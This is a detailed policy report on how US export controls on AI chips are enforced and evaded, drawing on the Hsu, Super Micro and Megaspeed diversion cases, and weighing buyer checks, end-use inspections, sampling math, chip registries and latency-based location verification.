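The rule is not currently in force because BIS suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it that day through January 10, 2027, without changing the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again, so companies have had to prepare for a rule whose return depends on trade negotiations.

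Sellers may still have to investigate partial ownership while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Under BIS's Red Flag 29, a seller that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a license (Mondaq, *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, 2026). Crowell & Moring considers this duty unaffected by the suspension (*BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026).

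The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for AI chips than for most other goods, because the headquarters rule already covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries even if the parent isn't listed. But it leaves a gap for mixed ownership. Suppose two listed Chinese companies own 30% and 20% of a data center business in Japan, and a Japanese investor owns the rest. A seller could reasonably decide that the business has no Chinese parent, whereas the Affiliates Rule would clearly require a license.

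### Testing the stated use

A buyer's statement can describe a plausible data center that does not exist or belongs to somebody else. The seller can ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a lease, audited accounts or an electricity contract. At 700 watts each, the 7,000 chips that Hsu agreed to buy would draw about 5 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company, so it would have struggled to produce an electricity contract for that much power.

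Some honest buyers, such as resellers, have no data center. A reseller normally stores servers for a short time before passing them on, so the seller has to ask for evidence about the reseller's customer. The reseller may refuse, because a seller that knows the customer's name could sell to that customer directly next time. An independent auditor could check the customer without revealing its name to the seller.

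Payments can also contradict the stated use. In October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, owner of the California technology company EarthMade, for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the papers named permissible end users and destinations. But *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies have little use for that many AI servers, so they were presumably paying on someone else's behalf.

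Hsu's payments were also suspicious. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on January 15, 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. Hao Global's bank could see both transfers, but Lenovo could see only the second. A seller could ask new customers to show where the money for a large order came from, although a smuggler might forge that evidence too.

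### Matching the documents

In the last step, an auditor looks for contradictions between the license, the shipping papers and the warehouse's records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of this reading on a platform run by BIS.

Agents found several contradictions of this kind around the New Jersey warehouse, according to Fox. His account remains an allegation.

| Document | What the paper showed | What contradicted it |
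|---|---|---|
| Export filings | Adapters bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport | A freight facility is a stop on a route and an unlikely final user |
| Invoice on a pallet | 100 H200s sold to an Australian company for use in Australia | The pallet was in a New Jersey warehouse used for relabeling |
| Bill of lading | Three pallets of "adapter groups" for a Hong Kong logistics company | Searches found no sign that the Sandkyan brand existed |
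| Warehouse delivery orders | Number of pallets, weight and dimensions | Normal paperwork would also describe the contents |

An auditor who samples export filings would see adapters, a Colorado exporter and no obvious link to Lenovo, but one who traces each baseboard from the serial numbers on Lenovo's invoices would find many of them missing. Because the sale was domestic, the lack of an export filing would not look suspicious in itself, so the auditor would have to ask for proof that the boards were installed in the United States.

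BIS could also search its filings for unusual combinations, such as a blank classification, a high declared value and a freight facility as the final destination. Agents found the adapter filings in the government's database in May 2025, but only after the tip led them to the shipping company. Nobody has published how many legitimate shipments such a search would flag, so it is hard to say whether BIS has enough staff to follow up on the results.

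Checks on shipping papers caught the Atlanta shipment. The smugglers lost 32 baseboards and had to find new warehouses and workers. Relabeling also involved more people, any of whom could talk. The Department of Justice's complaint against Gong describes a group chat with 20 to 30 members and a worker who suspected that the job "was not a good thing". An imperfect check can therefore make smuggling easier to detect later.

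Even a perfect match before shipment cannot show what happens after delivery. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that a contractor has pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade export controls and to obstruct justice.

### The paper promises behind H200 sales to China

President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China on the same day that prosecutors revealed Operation Gatekeeper. The resulting BIS rule of January 2026 gives Chinese buyers a legal way to get some of the chips that Hsu had smuggled. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so it qualifies, while the B200 is well above the limit.

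The applicant must also supply nine certifications, and BIS promises to confirm the relevant parts routinely. Some are much easier to confirm than others.

| Promise | What BIS could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The chips match their stated performance | A certificate from an independent US laboratory | Who uses the chips after export |
| Exports to China stay within the volume cap | Export filings and the seller's US sales records | Whether chips sold for US use stayed there |
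| US customers will not wait longer for chips | Order backlogs and customers' complaints | How factories would otherwise have used their capacity |
| No military or other prohibited users | Blacklists and public procurement records | Users that the buyer conceals |
| The buyer screens customers who rent the chips | A written description and a list of intended users | Whether the buyer follows its own procedures |
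| Trained model weights will not go to undisclosed users | Very little from outside the buyer's systems | Where copies of the files have gone |

Laboratory testing is the strongest of these safeguards. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in the parties. It chooses a sample from each shipment and measures processing power, memory and connection speeds. This should make it hard to pass off a B200 as an H200. But the laboratory earns a fee for each job, and an exporter that finds it too strict can choose another. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which provides some protection against lax testing.

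Testing also brings chips bound for China into US export filings. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the US before going to China. Servers shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory don't appear in those filings.

The volume cap limits the total computing power of a product exported to China to 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s for US use, the cap would be 500,000. A chip that has been on sale for years therefore begins with a large allowance.

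BIS can count exports from its own records, but it has to rely on sellers for the US total, and Nvidia can only estimate where many of its end customers are. If a seller recorded smuggled chips as domestic sales, as Lenovo did with Hsu's first order, those chips could even increase the legal allowance for China, though the effect would be small compared with Nvidia's total sales.

The promise about factory capacity is harder to test because it concerns what would have happened without the exports. American customers can report late deliveries, but they cannot tell whether a factory would otherwise have made more chips for them.

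Most of the remaining promises depend on the buyer in China. The applicant must report how the buyer secures its building and screens remote users, and must list any intended remote users linked to eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS can reject a weak description before approving a license. After approval, restrictions on BIS investigations inside China make it hard to learn whether the buyer is keeping its promises. If an informant later named an undisclosed user, the false list would still be useful evidence.

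BIS's own paperwork estimate suggests that it may not expect exporters to do much work. The agency predicted 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. An exporter could hardly collect nine certifications in that time, let alone investigate whether they are true.

### What stricter customer checks would add

Exporters already do know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but these mostly consist of collecting documents. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the seller also identify the buyer's ultimate owners, directors and facilities, screen them with software that looks for links to restricted companies, and sign a statement that it has resolved any red flags. Accredited auditors would review whether sellers had done this properly, although no accreditation system exists yet.

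They rate both measures as medium in effectiveness, meaning a sophisticated smuggler could still evade them. Ownership software depends on the quality of its data, and a check before the sale cannot monitor the buyer afterward. They give a low rating to comparing the stated use with the buyer's business, because even a moderately resourced smuggler could set up or buy a front company with a suitable business. These ratings are the pair's judgments, and nobody has tested the measures on real smuggling attempts.

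Operation Gatekeeper suggests doing the checks in a different order for less careful front companies. Hsu owned Hao Global himself, so a search for hidden Chinese owners might well have found nothing. Asking why a shell company needed thousands of AI chips would have been more useful. The low rating makes sense for smugglers who prepare a better front, but sellers should ask this easy question first because many smugglers may not bother to prepare one. The Wire China quotes Grunewald as saying that many people seem to smuggle chips opportunistically, including some from legitimate trading companies.

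Audits address the risk that a seller will skip the checks to save a sale. BIS could compare a seller's KYC reports with its licenses, invoices and shipping records, and ask about any customer missing from the reports. It would have to include domestic invoices to cover a buyer like Hsu. It would also have to add up purchases by related companies, or a buyer could stay below the reporting threshold by dividing its order among them.

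Honest sellers bear most of the burden of checking buyers. BIS published a list of red flags and diligence expectations for AI chips in May 2025, and a company that ignores them could face a harsher penalty, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). If the Affiliates Rule returns, a seller could be liable even if it did not know about a buyer's hidden owner, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026). Large companies can buy ownership databases and hire investigators, but a small reseller may find it cheaper to turn away unfamiliar foreign customers.

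The November 2026 rule on rented computing power also requires sellers to foreign data centers to keep records of how those data centers screen their own customers. If a data center refuses to provide the information, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This makes it risky for sellers to stay ignorant, but a customer that withholds information because of genuine privacy obligations can look like a smuggler.

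False alarms would be common even with a fairly accurate check. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 buyers are smugglers, and a check flags 60% of smugglers and 5% of honest buyers. It would flag 6 smugglers and about 50 honest buyers, so roughly eight of every nine flagged buyers would be honest. Refusing every flagged buyer would be expensive and unfair. It would be better to use the flag to decide who has to provide more evidence.

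Sellers can limit that burden by concentrating their checks on large orders from new customers. Hsu's first order was worth $10.8 million. A $5,000 visit to the supposed end user would have added less than 0.1% to the cost, whereas the same visit for a single $25,000 chip would add 20%.

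## Inspecting chips after delivery

A seller can investigate a buyer before a sale, but someone must inspect after delivery to learn whether the buyer kept the chips. In an end-use check, officials visit to confirm that exported goods are at the place and with the party listed in the export papers. BIS has export control officers abroad to do these checks. A seller can also send its own staff, and BIS can require this as a condition of an export. Avellar and Grunewald propose letting accredited private auditors inspect as well.

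### How an end-use check runs

Avellar and Grunewald propose a procedure in which the data center first submits its export license, end-use statement, shipping and receiving logs, a map of its racks and an inventory with serial numbers. It also names the employees who will guide the visit and supplies their credentials. At the site, inspectors choose a random sample of chips and compare their serial numbers with those reported to BIS. They test whether the equipment works, look for tampered labels and take photographs that record the time and place. Their report lists any discrepancies and the company's explanations, and BIS can consult it when the license comes up for renewal.

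The most important of these documents is the list of serial numbers of the servers that should be at the site. It should come from the manufacturer or seller, because a buyer who has secretly resold 500 servers can leave them off its own inventory. Inspectors should draw their sample from that list and then look for those servers, because a sample drawn from the servers on the shelves can't include a missing one.

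BIS often has no list of the chips in a particular building, because export filings do not include that information. A chip registry would help. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even without one, an inspector may notice that a building could not hold as many chips as the customer bought.

Inspectors also need permission to enter, which is easier to get from a company that is waiting for a license. Until November 2026, companies could ship chips to Thailand without a license, so BIS could not make admitting inspectors a license condition. It now has more leverage over new shipments than over servers that arrived earlier. Nvidia has since told Dell and Super Micro to suspend deliveries of its AI servers to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Customers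 who want deliveries to resume may be more willing to let inspectors count the servers they already have.

### How many inspectors BIS has

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 export control officers conducting end-use checks overseas, as reported in Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. Those officers are responsible for all the goods that BIS controls, of which AI chips are a small part. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects.

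BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, and Congress has since approved another $44 million and provided for new officers in Taiwan and Finland, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). One officer in each place would bring the total to 13. For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its duties.

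Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, he contrasts this with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case alone. The figures measure different things, but they show how easily a large smuggling network could outspend the inspectors.

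More officers would not solve the problem of access in China. Lawmakers at the hearing asked whether Beijing was delaying end-use checks. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, said he had not yet seen evidence of requests being blocked for extended periods, though he agreed that year-long delays would be unreasonable. A year is a large part of an AI chip's useful life, and it is plenty of time to make a warehouse look compliant before inspectors arrive.

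### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men associated with Super Micro: co-founder and board member Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which allegedly had a logistics company repack many of them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

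Prosecutors call the buyer only "Company-1". Bloomberg's unnamed sources identified it as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and said some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Alibaba denies any involvement. When Bloomberg published its report in May, US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing, and reporters could not reach OBON for comment.

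The buyer accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, audited the buyer, and paused shipments in October 2024. It paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May.

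Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get such holds removed. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, also describes allegations that, for the audits, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if the buyer had enough data center space.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team ordered another review. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. The buyer also allegedly paid for an auditor's entertainment during the visit. Several days later, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to the company.

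BIS scheduled its own inspection for December. Before it took place, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto them, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. One defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment. Prosecutors also accused Sun of making false statements to the Commerce Department officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

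The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it fooled the officer. BIS had stopped the shipments four months earlier, so it presumably already had doubts. But the method would have fooled an inspector who only compared stickers with a list. Using a warehouse also helped, because an inspector wouldn't expect boxed servers to be running. Inspectors could have asked staff to unpack a few servers and switch them on, then checked the chips' cryptographic identities. They could also have compared the equipment with photographs from the August audit, if Super Micro had taken any and shared them.

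### A buyer without enough electricity

US officials told Bloomberg that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data center space it would have needed for the servers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation, so a new site of that size would have been easy to notice.

The officials' figure is plausible. At about $400,000 for a server with eight H100s, $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers containing 50,000 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 35 megawatts, and the servers' other components and cooling would add a lot more.

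Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and said that servers are assets that help start-ups raise money and secure data center space. This is a fair defense of a first order, since a young company may well buy servers before its building is ready. It is less convincing for a customer that keeps ordering for two years, because stored servers lose value and earn nothing. A seller could accept the growth plan but ask when the power will be connected, and an inspector could visit shortly after that date.

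### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), so the charges against them remain allegations.

Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. In October a shareholder sued its directors and officers, accusing them of enabling the scheme (Lotshaw, 2026, *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions*). Singapore is separately investigating Super Micro and other companies over possible false declarations about server purchases. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes (Mint, *What to know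 about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

### What a random sample can reveal

Inspectors rarely have time to check every server, but they can detect large losses by checking a random sample. Suppose a data center should hold 1,000 servers and 100 of them are gone. A server chosen at random from the list has a 90% chance of being there. The chance that 30 randomly chosen servers are all there is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so an inspector who checks 30 has about a 96% chance of finding that at least one is missing. The same sample size works almost as well for a site with 10,000 servers, as long as 10% are missing.

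If the smugglers have filled the gaps with dummies and the inspector recognizes only one in five of them, each sampled server has only a 2% chance of exposing the fraud. The chance of catching it with 30 servers then falls to 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

Even 45% may be too optimistic, because that figure holds only if missing one dummy doesn't make an inspector more likely to miss the next. Dummies from the same workshop probably look alike, so an inspector who misses the first will probably miss the others. In the worst case, the chance of detection is only about 19%, and even the largest sample can't raise it above 20%.

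A better test helps much more than a larger sample. If the inspector could recognize four in five dummies by switching on the servers, a sample of 30 would expose the fraud about 92% of the time. With the weaker test, the inspector would need to check about 125 servers to reach the same detection rate, and even that would work only if the dummies differed from one another.

Inspectors have to spread the sample across servers because smugglers usually move whole servers. Checking all 32 chips in four servers therefore reveals little more than checking one chip in each. If 10% of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks four has about a 34% chance of finding a missing one. Checking one chip in each of 30 servers takes more walking but raises the chance to 96%.

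These figures assume that somebody visits the site. If BIS visits one site in 20 each year, chosen at random, a 96% chance of catching a given site that year falls to about 5%, and a 45% chance falls to about 2%.

### How to spend inspectors' time

Once inspectors have properly checked 30 servers at a site, they should usually move on to another. Checking 30 more at the same site would raise the chance of finding a gap there from 96% to 99.8%, while checking 30 at a second site with the same problem would give them a nearly 96% chance of finding it there too.

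Choosing the right sites matters even more. Suppose there are 200 data centers, 10 of them have diverted chips, and BIS can visit 10 a year. Random visits would reach a diverter once every two years on average. If BIS first screened the sites on paper, and the screen flagged 60% of the diverters and 5% of the honest sites, it would flag about 16 sites, 6 of them diverters. Visiting 10 of those sites would reach about 4 diverters a year.

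The Super Micro case suggests screening for customers that buy far more servers than they can power, keep them in a warehouse for months, or resume large orders as soon as a compliance hold ends. BIS could check for excess purchases remotely if it had the sales records and a rough figure for the site's electricity supply. BIS should still visit a few sites at random, since smugglers will learn what triggers the screen.

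Surprise visits would also help, because preparing a warehouse takes time. They would help less against a smuggler who keeps thousands of dummies on hand, though the smuggler would still have to pay for the dummies and their storage.

A more basic limit is that inspections of declared sites can miss chips held elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities. The agency then began using a much wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors likewise need trade data, tips and financial records to find undeclared buyers and warehouses.

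### Inspecting by video

Video lets an inspector in Washington examine a server in Bangkok without traveling there. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions of video inspection and rate the effectiveness of both as medium, compared with high for an in-person visit.

In the first, the data center installs fixed cameras that send encrypted video to the inspector. Each camera's hardware holds a cryptographic certificate to prove which device the footage came from. Each camera is also in view of another, which would record any tampering. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. The nuclear agency's cameras are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with the right certificates, but could not confirm that it embeds the time and location in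 its footage.

Fixed cameras would have a large advantage over scheduled visits because they could record people preparing a warehouse for inspection, as surveillance cameras allegedly did with Sun. An inspector who arrives on the appointed day sees only the finished warehouse. However, a data center's other tenants may not want a foreign government watching their equipment, and somebody has to review the footage.

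In the second version, an employee walks through the building with a camera while the auditor gives directions, such as to show a particular rack, open a server or hold up a code. These unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or AI-generated video. Walkthroughs need no installation, so they suit small sites and quick follow-ups to a warning sign.

A walkthrough is less effective at detecting physical dummies, because a genuine video can show a replica server. An inspector who struggles to recognize a dummy in person will do worse through a screen. The auditor should ask staff to power up servers chosen from the seller's list, then verify the chips' identities while they are running. Location verification, which checks a running chip's location by timing its responses to a trusted server, could supplement both kinds of video.

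### Asking for chips back

BIS could also require data centers to send chips to inspectors. It would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check and return them. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high.

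The method works well against smugglers who have sold nearly all their chips. If 90% of a buyer's chips are in China, there is a 99% chance that at least one of two requested chips will be missing. Keeping a few real chips would not protect the buyer, because it does not know which serial numbers BIS will choose. The buyer could put the requested number on another chip or a replica, so the embassy would have to check the chip's cryptographic identity as well as its label.

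The deadline is tight, but a smuggler might be able to meet it, since Shenzhen is only a few hours from Bangkok by air. However, the smuggler would need the Chinese customer to remove the chip from a working server and hand it over, and would then have to get it through customs again.

Avellar and Grunewald expect little burden on honest owners, because data centers already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45% were replaced each year, or nine in every 2,000. Two requests a year would add little to that, but if 10% of the chips were missing, they would detect the shortfall only 19% of the time. A 96% chance of detection would take 30 requests, more than three times the normal number of yearly replacements in a data center of 2,000 chips. Newer chips may also be harder to remove, because manufacturers build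 them into tightly integrated racks. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock, at its own expense.

Honest owners will also miss some deadlines. If a courier delays 2% of packages, an owner who receives 30 requests has a 45% chance of at least one late chip. A late arrival should therefore lead to a second request or a visit before anyone accuses the owner of smuggling.

Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a counterfeit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

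| Method | Main cost | Burden on the data center | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in person | Inspectors' time and travel | High, since outsiders enter the building | Staged equipment, and too few visits |
| Fixed cameras | Installation and reviewing footage | High at first, then lower | Fake video, and tenants' objections |
| Directed walkthrough | An auditor's time and an employee's | Moderate | Convincing replicas |
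| Return request | Embassy staff, storage and couriers | Low for a few chips, higher for many | Small leaks, and honest delays |

### Private auditors and who pays them

Private auditors could do any of these inspections, which would spare BIS from hiring hundreds of officers. The companies that profit from the trade could pay the auditors. Auditors would need confidential export filings, which BIS could provide through a secure platform. The sales contract would also need to give auditors a right of entry because, unlike a government, they cannot threaten to withhold a license.

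Private auditors would have the same conflict of interest as the laboratories that test H200s bound for China, since a company could hire a more lenient auditor next time. A seller's own compliance staff face a similar problem, since a bad report loses their employer a customer. At Super Micro, the compliance team repeatedly raised concerns, but senior people on the sales side allegedly undermined the holds and influenced the choice of auditor, neither of which accreditation alone would have prevented.

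BIS could reduce conflicts of interest by assigning auditors itself, paying them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rotating them so that no auditor inspects the same customer year after year. Companies would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't choose a lenient auditor. BIS could also ban gifts and entertainment, though violations abroad would be hard to detect.

Government officers could then spend part of their time checking the auditors. Suppose auditors inspect 200 sites a year and BIS revisits 10 of them at random. If one auditor were responsible for 20 of the sites, BIS would have about a two-in-three chance of rechecking at least one of them. The officers would have to arrive soon after the auditor, before the site changed for legitimate reasons or a dishonest operator could sell the servers and claim they were stolen after the audit.

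## Tracing chips through resale and confirming where they run

A data center can sell its servers the day after passing an inspection. Its export papers will still accurately describe the first sale, but they don't cover the next owner. The license names the original buyer, and the end-use statement records what that buyer intended at the time.

US law covers resales because its rules still apply to the chips after the first sale. But BIS usually learns of a sale from a license application or export declaration, which smugglers either falsify or don't file. Lawful resales can also escape its notice. If one Japanese company sells 200 servers to another, the deal normally needs no US license, so BIS's records still list the seller as the owner.

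Manufacturers have the same problem. Gigabyte traced the Blackwell rack found in Shanghai to its customer in Malaysia, but a manufacturer's sales records normally end with the buyer.

### A registry of serial numbers and owners

Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. They believe BIS already has the power to require this. Avellar and Grunewald want a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which officials could check against other reports to find inconsistencies and patterns of diversion. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a registry that would also record the place or country where each chip is running.

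A server that passes through two middlemen might generate entries like these:

| Event | Who reports it | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| A server builder sells to a distributor | The server builder | The serial numbers of the server and its eight chips, and the first owner |
| The distributor sells to a reseller in Singapore | The distributor | The new owner and the date |
| The reseller sells to a data center in Malaysia | The reseller | The new owner, the license number and the delivery address |
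| The data center installs the server | The data center | The building where the chips should be |
| The data center sells the server two years later | The data center | The next owner and its country |

The seller should report a sale, and BIS should ask the buyer to confirm it. Otherwise, a smuggler could register chips to a real company without its knowledge.

BIS would need to see every entry, but most other users would need much less. A company offered used servers only needs a yes or no answer on whether the serial numbers belong to the seller. An accredited auditor could see the entries for the site it is inspecting. Malaysia's customs service could see the chips registered in Malaysia, which would answer its trade minister's request for a list of importers. Suppliers should not be able to see their resellers' customers, because resellers fear that suppliers would take those customers.

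Foreign sellers would have to tell an American agency who their customers are, even when neither party is American and the chips stay in the same country. They would also have to record serial numbers, and could face a penalty for failing to report an otherwise legal sale. Some would have to reconcile these requirements with local privacy law or confidentiality clauses in their contracts. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS could get enough cooperation from re-exporters and foreign governments everywhere.

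The United States has some leverage because these sellers want more chips. BIS could make registration a condition of new licenses, and Nvidia could require it in its contracts. If Nvidia also refused to support unregistered chips, honest buyers would pay less for them, and sellers would have a commercial reason to keep the registry current. BIS could start by adding serial numbers to the monthly reports it now requires for shipments to US-owned companies in the five newly licensed countries.

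A registry makes it riskier for an owner to sell chips secretly, though it does not prevent the sale. The owner remains responsible for the chips it has sold, and an inspector may ask to see them at any time. If one of them is later found in a Chinese laboratory, its serial number identifies the last registered owner.

Mobile phones have a similar system. Each phone has an identification number, and a network can refuse service if the number is on a register of stolen phones. IAPS describes this as a precedent for remote checks on chips. However, a phone is not much use without a network, whereas a smuggled AI chip can work for years without connecting to anything outside the building. A chip registry therefore depends on inspectors or on some way of making the chips report in.

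### The gap at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in one of the two largest alleged diversion cases, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves at least 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted these chips. Some may have been in a warehouse awaiting installation when Nvidia counted, and Megaspeed may have lawfully resold others or returned them as faulty. If it moved chips between subsidiaries in different countries, the same chip could also appear twice in import records.

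With a registry, investigators could have tested each of these explanations. A resold chip would have a new owner on file, a stored chip would have a warehouse address to visit, and double counting would show up as a repeated serial number. An inspector could also have found the gap quickly. If 37% of the chips on a list are missing, a random check of 10 has a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip.

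Investigators instead had to assemble the record from sellers and site visits. The Commerce and Justice departments gave most of the following dates in a joint statement that MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, summarized:

- **2024:** Commerce opened its investigation.
- **May 2025:** Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records.
- **June 2025:** Commerce agents and Singaporean authorities carried out an on-site check and interviewed a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list.
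- **Late 2025:** The Justice Department took over the case, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **November 17, 2026:** The departments published their joint statement.
- **November 23, 2026:** Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List.

At least four months passed between the opening of the case and the request for Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales. A registry would have given investigators much of that information on the first day.

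Another 17 months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and the decision to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) describes the no-sell list as internal to Nvidia, so a reseller with servers in stock might not have known about it. The Entity List is public, and BIS will now, by default, refuse any license to supply Megaspeed.

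Commerce based the blacklisting on the risk that chips could reach unauthorized users, not on a finding of guilt. The two departments promised to prosecute any crime that "may have occurred". Megaspeed says its business is lawful and it complies with US export controls, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of the other six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary. Alibaba calls Apex's listing a mistake and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

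Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the US National Security Council, thinks the listing is much weaker than it looks. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), he objects that BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, so the company might still obtain chips made abroad if no other US rule covers them. The November license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand does cover such chips, but its case-by-case review is more lenient than a presumption of denial.

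The case also suggests that a registry should record secured lenders as well as owners. Apex reportedly lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary that pledged its entire business as collateral. A lender in that position may be able to claim the chips if the borrower fails to pay.

### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

Location verification would let BIS check a registry entry without sending an inspector. GPS is unreliable for this because its signals often cannot get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The signals are also easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who built spoofing equipment for about $200.

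Most proposals instead measure how quickly a chip answers a message. This takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. Every chip has a different key.
2. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock. The challenge is a new random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
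4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

The signature identifies the chip, and the response time limits how far it can be from the server. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, each millisecond of response time allows for at most 100 km of distance, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of the server.

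Suppose a company registers a chip at a data center in Kuala Lumpur and then smuggles it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. When a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a challenge, the challenge and reply travel about 5,000 km in total. That takes at least 25 milliseconds, so the chip cannot meet a 5-millisecond limit. Leaving another computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer would not help the smuggler, because that computer lacks the chip's key and would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the reply.

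Radio and laser signals can travel faster than signals in fiber, at up to 300 km per millisecond. Even at that speed, the round trip would take almost 17 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond limit leaves plenty of margin.

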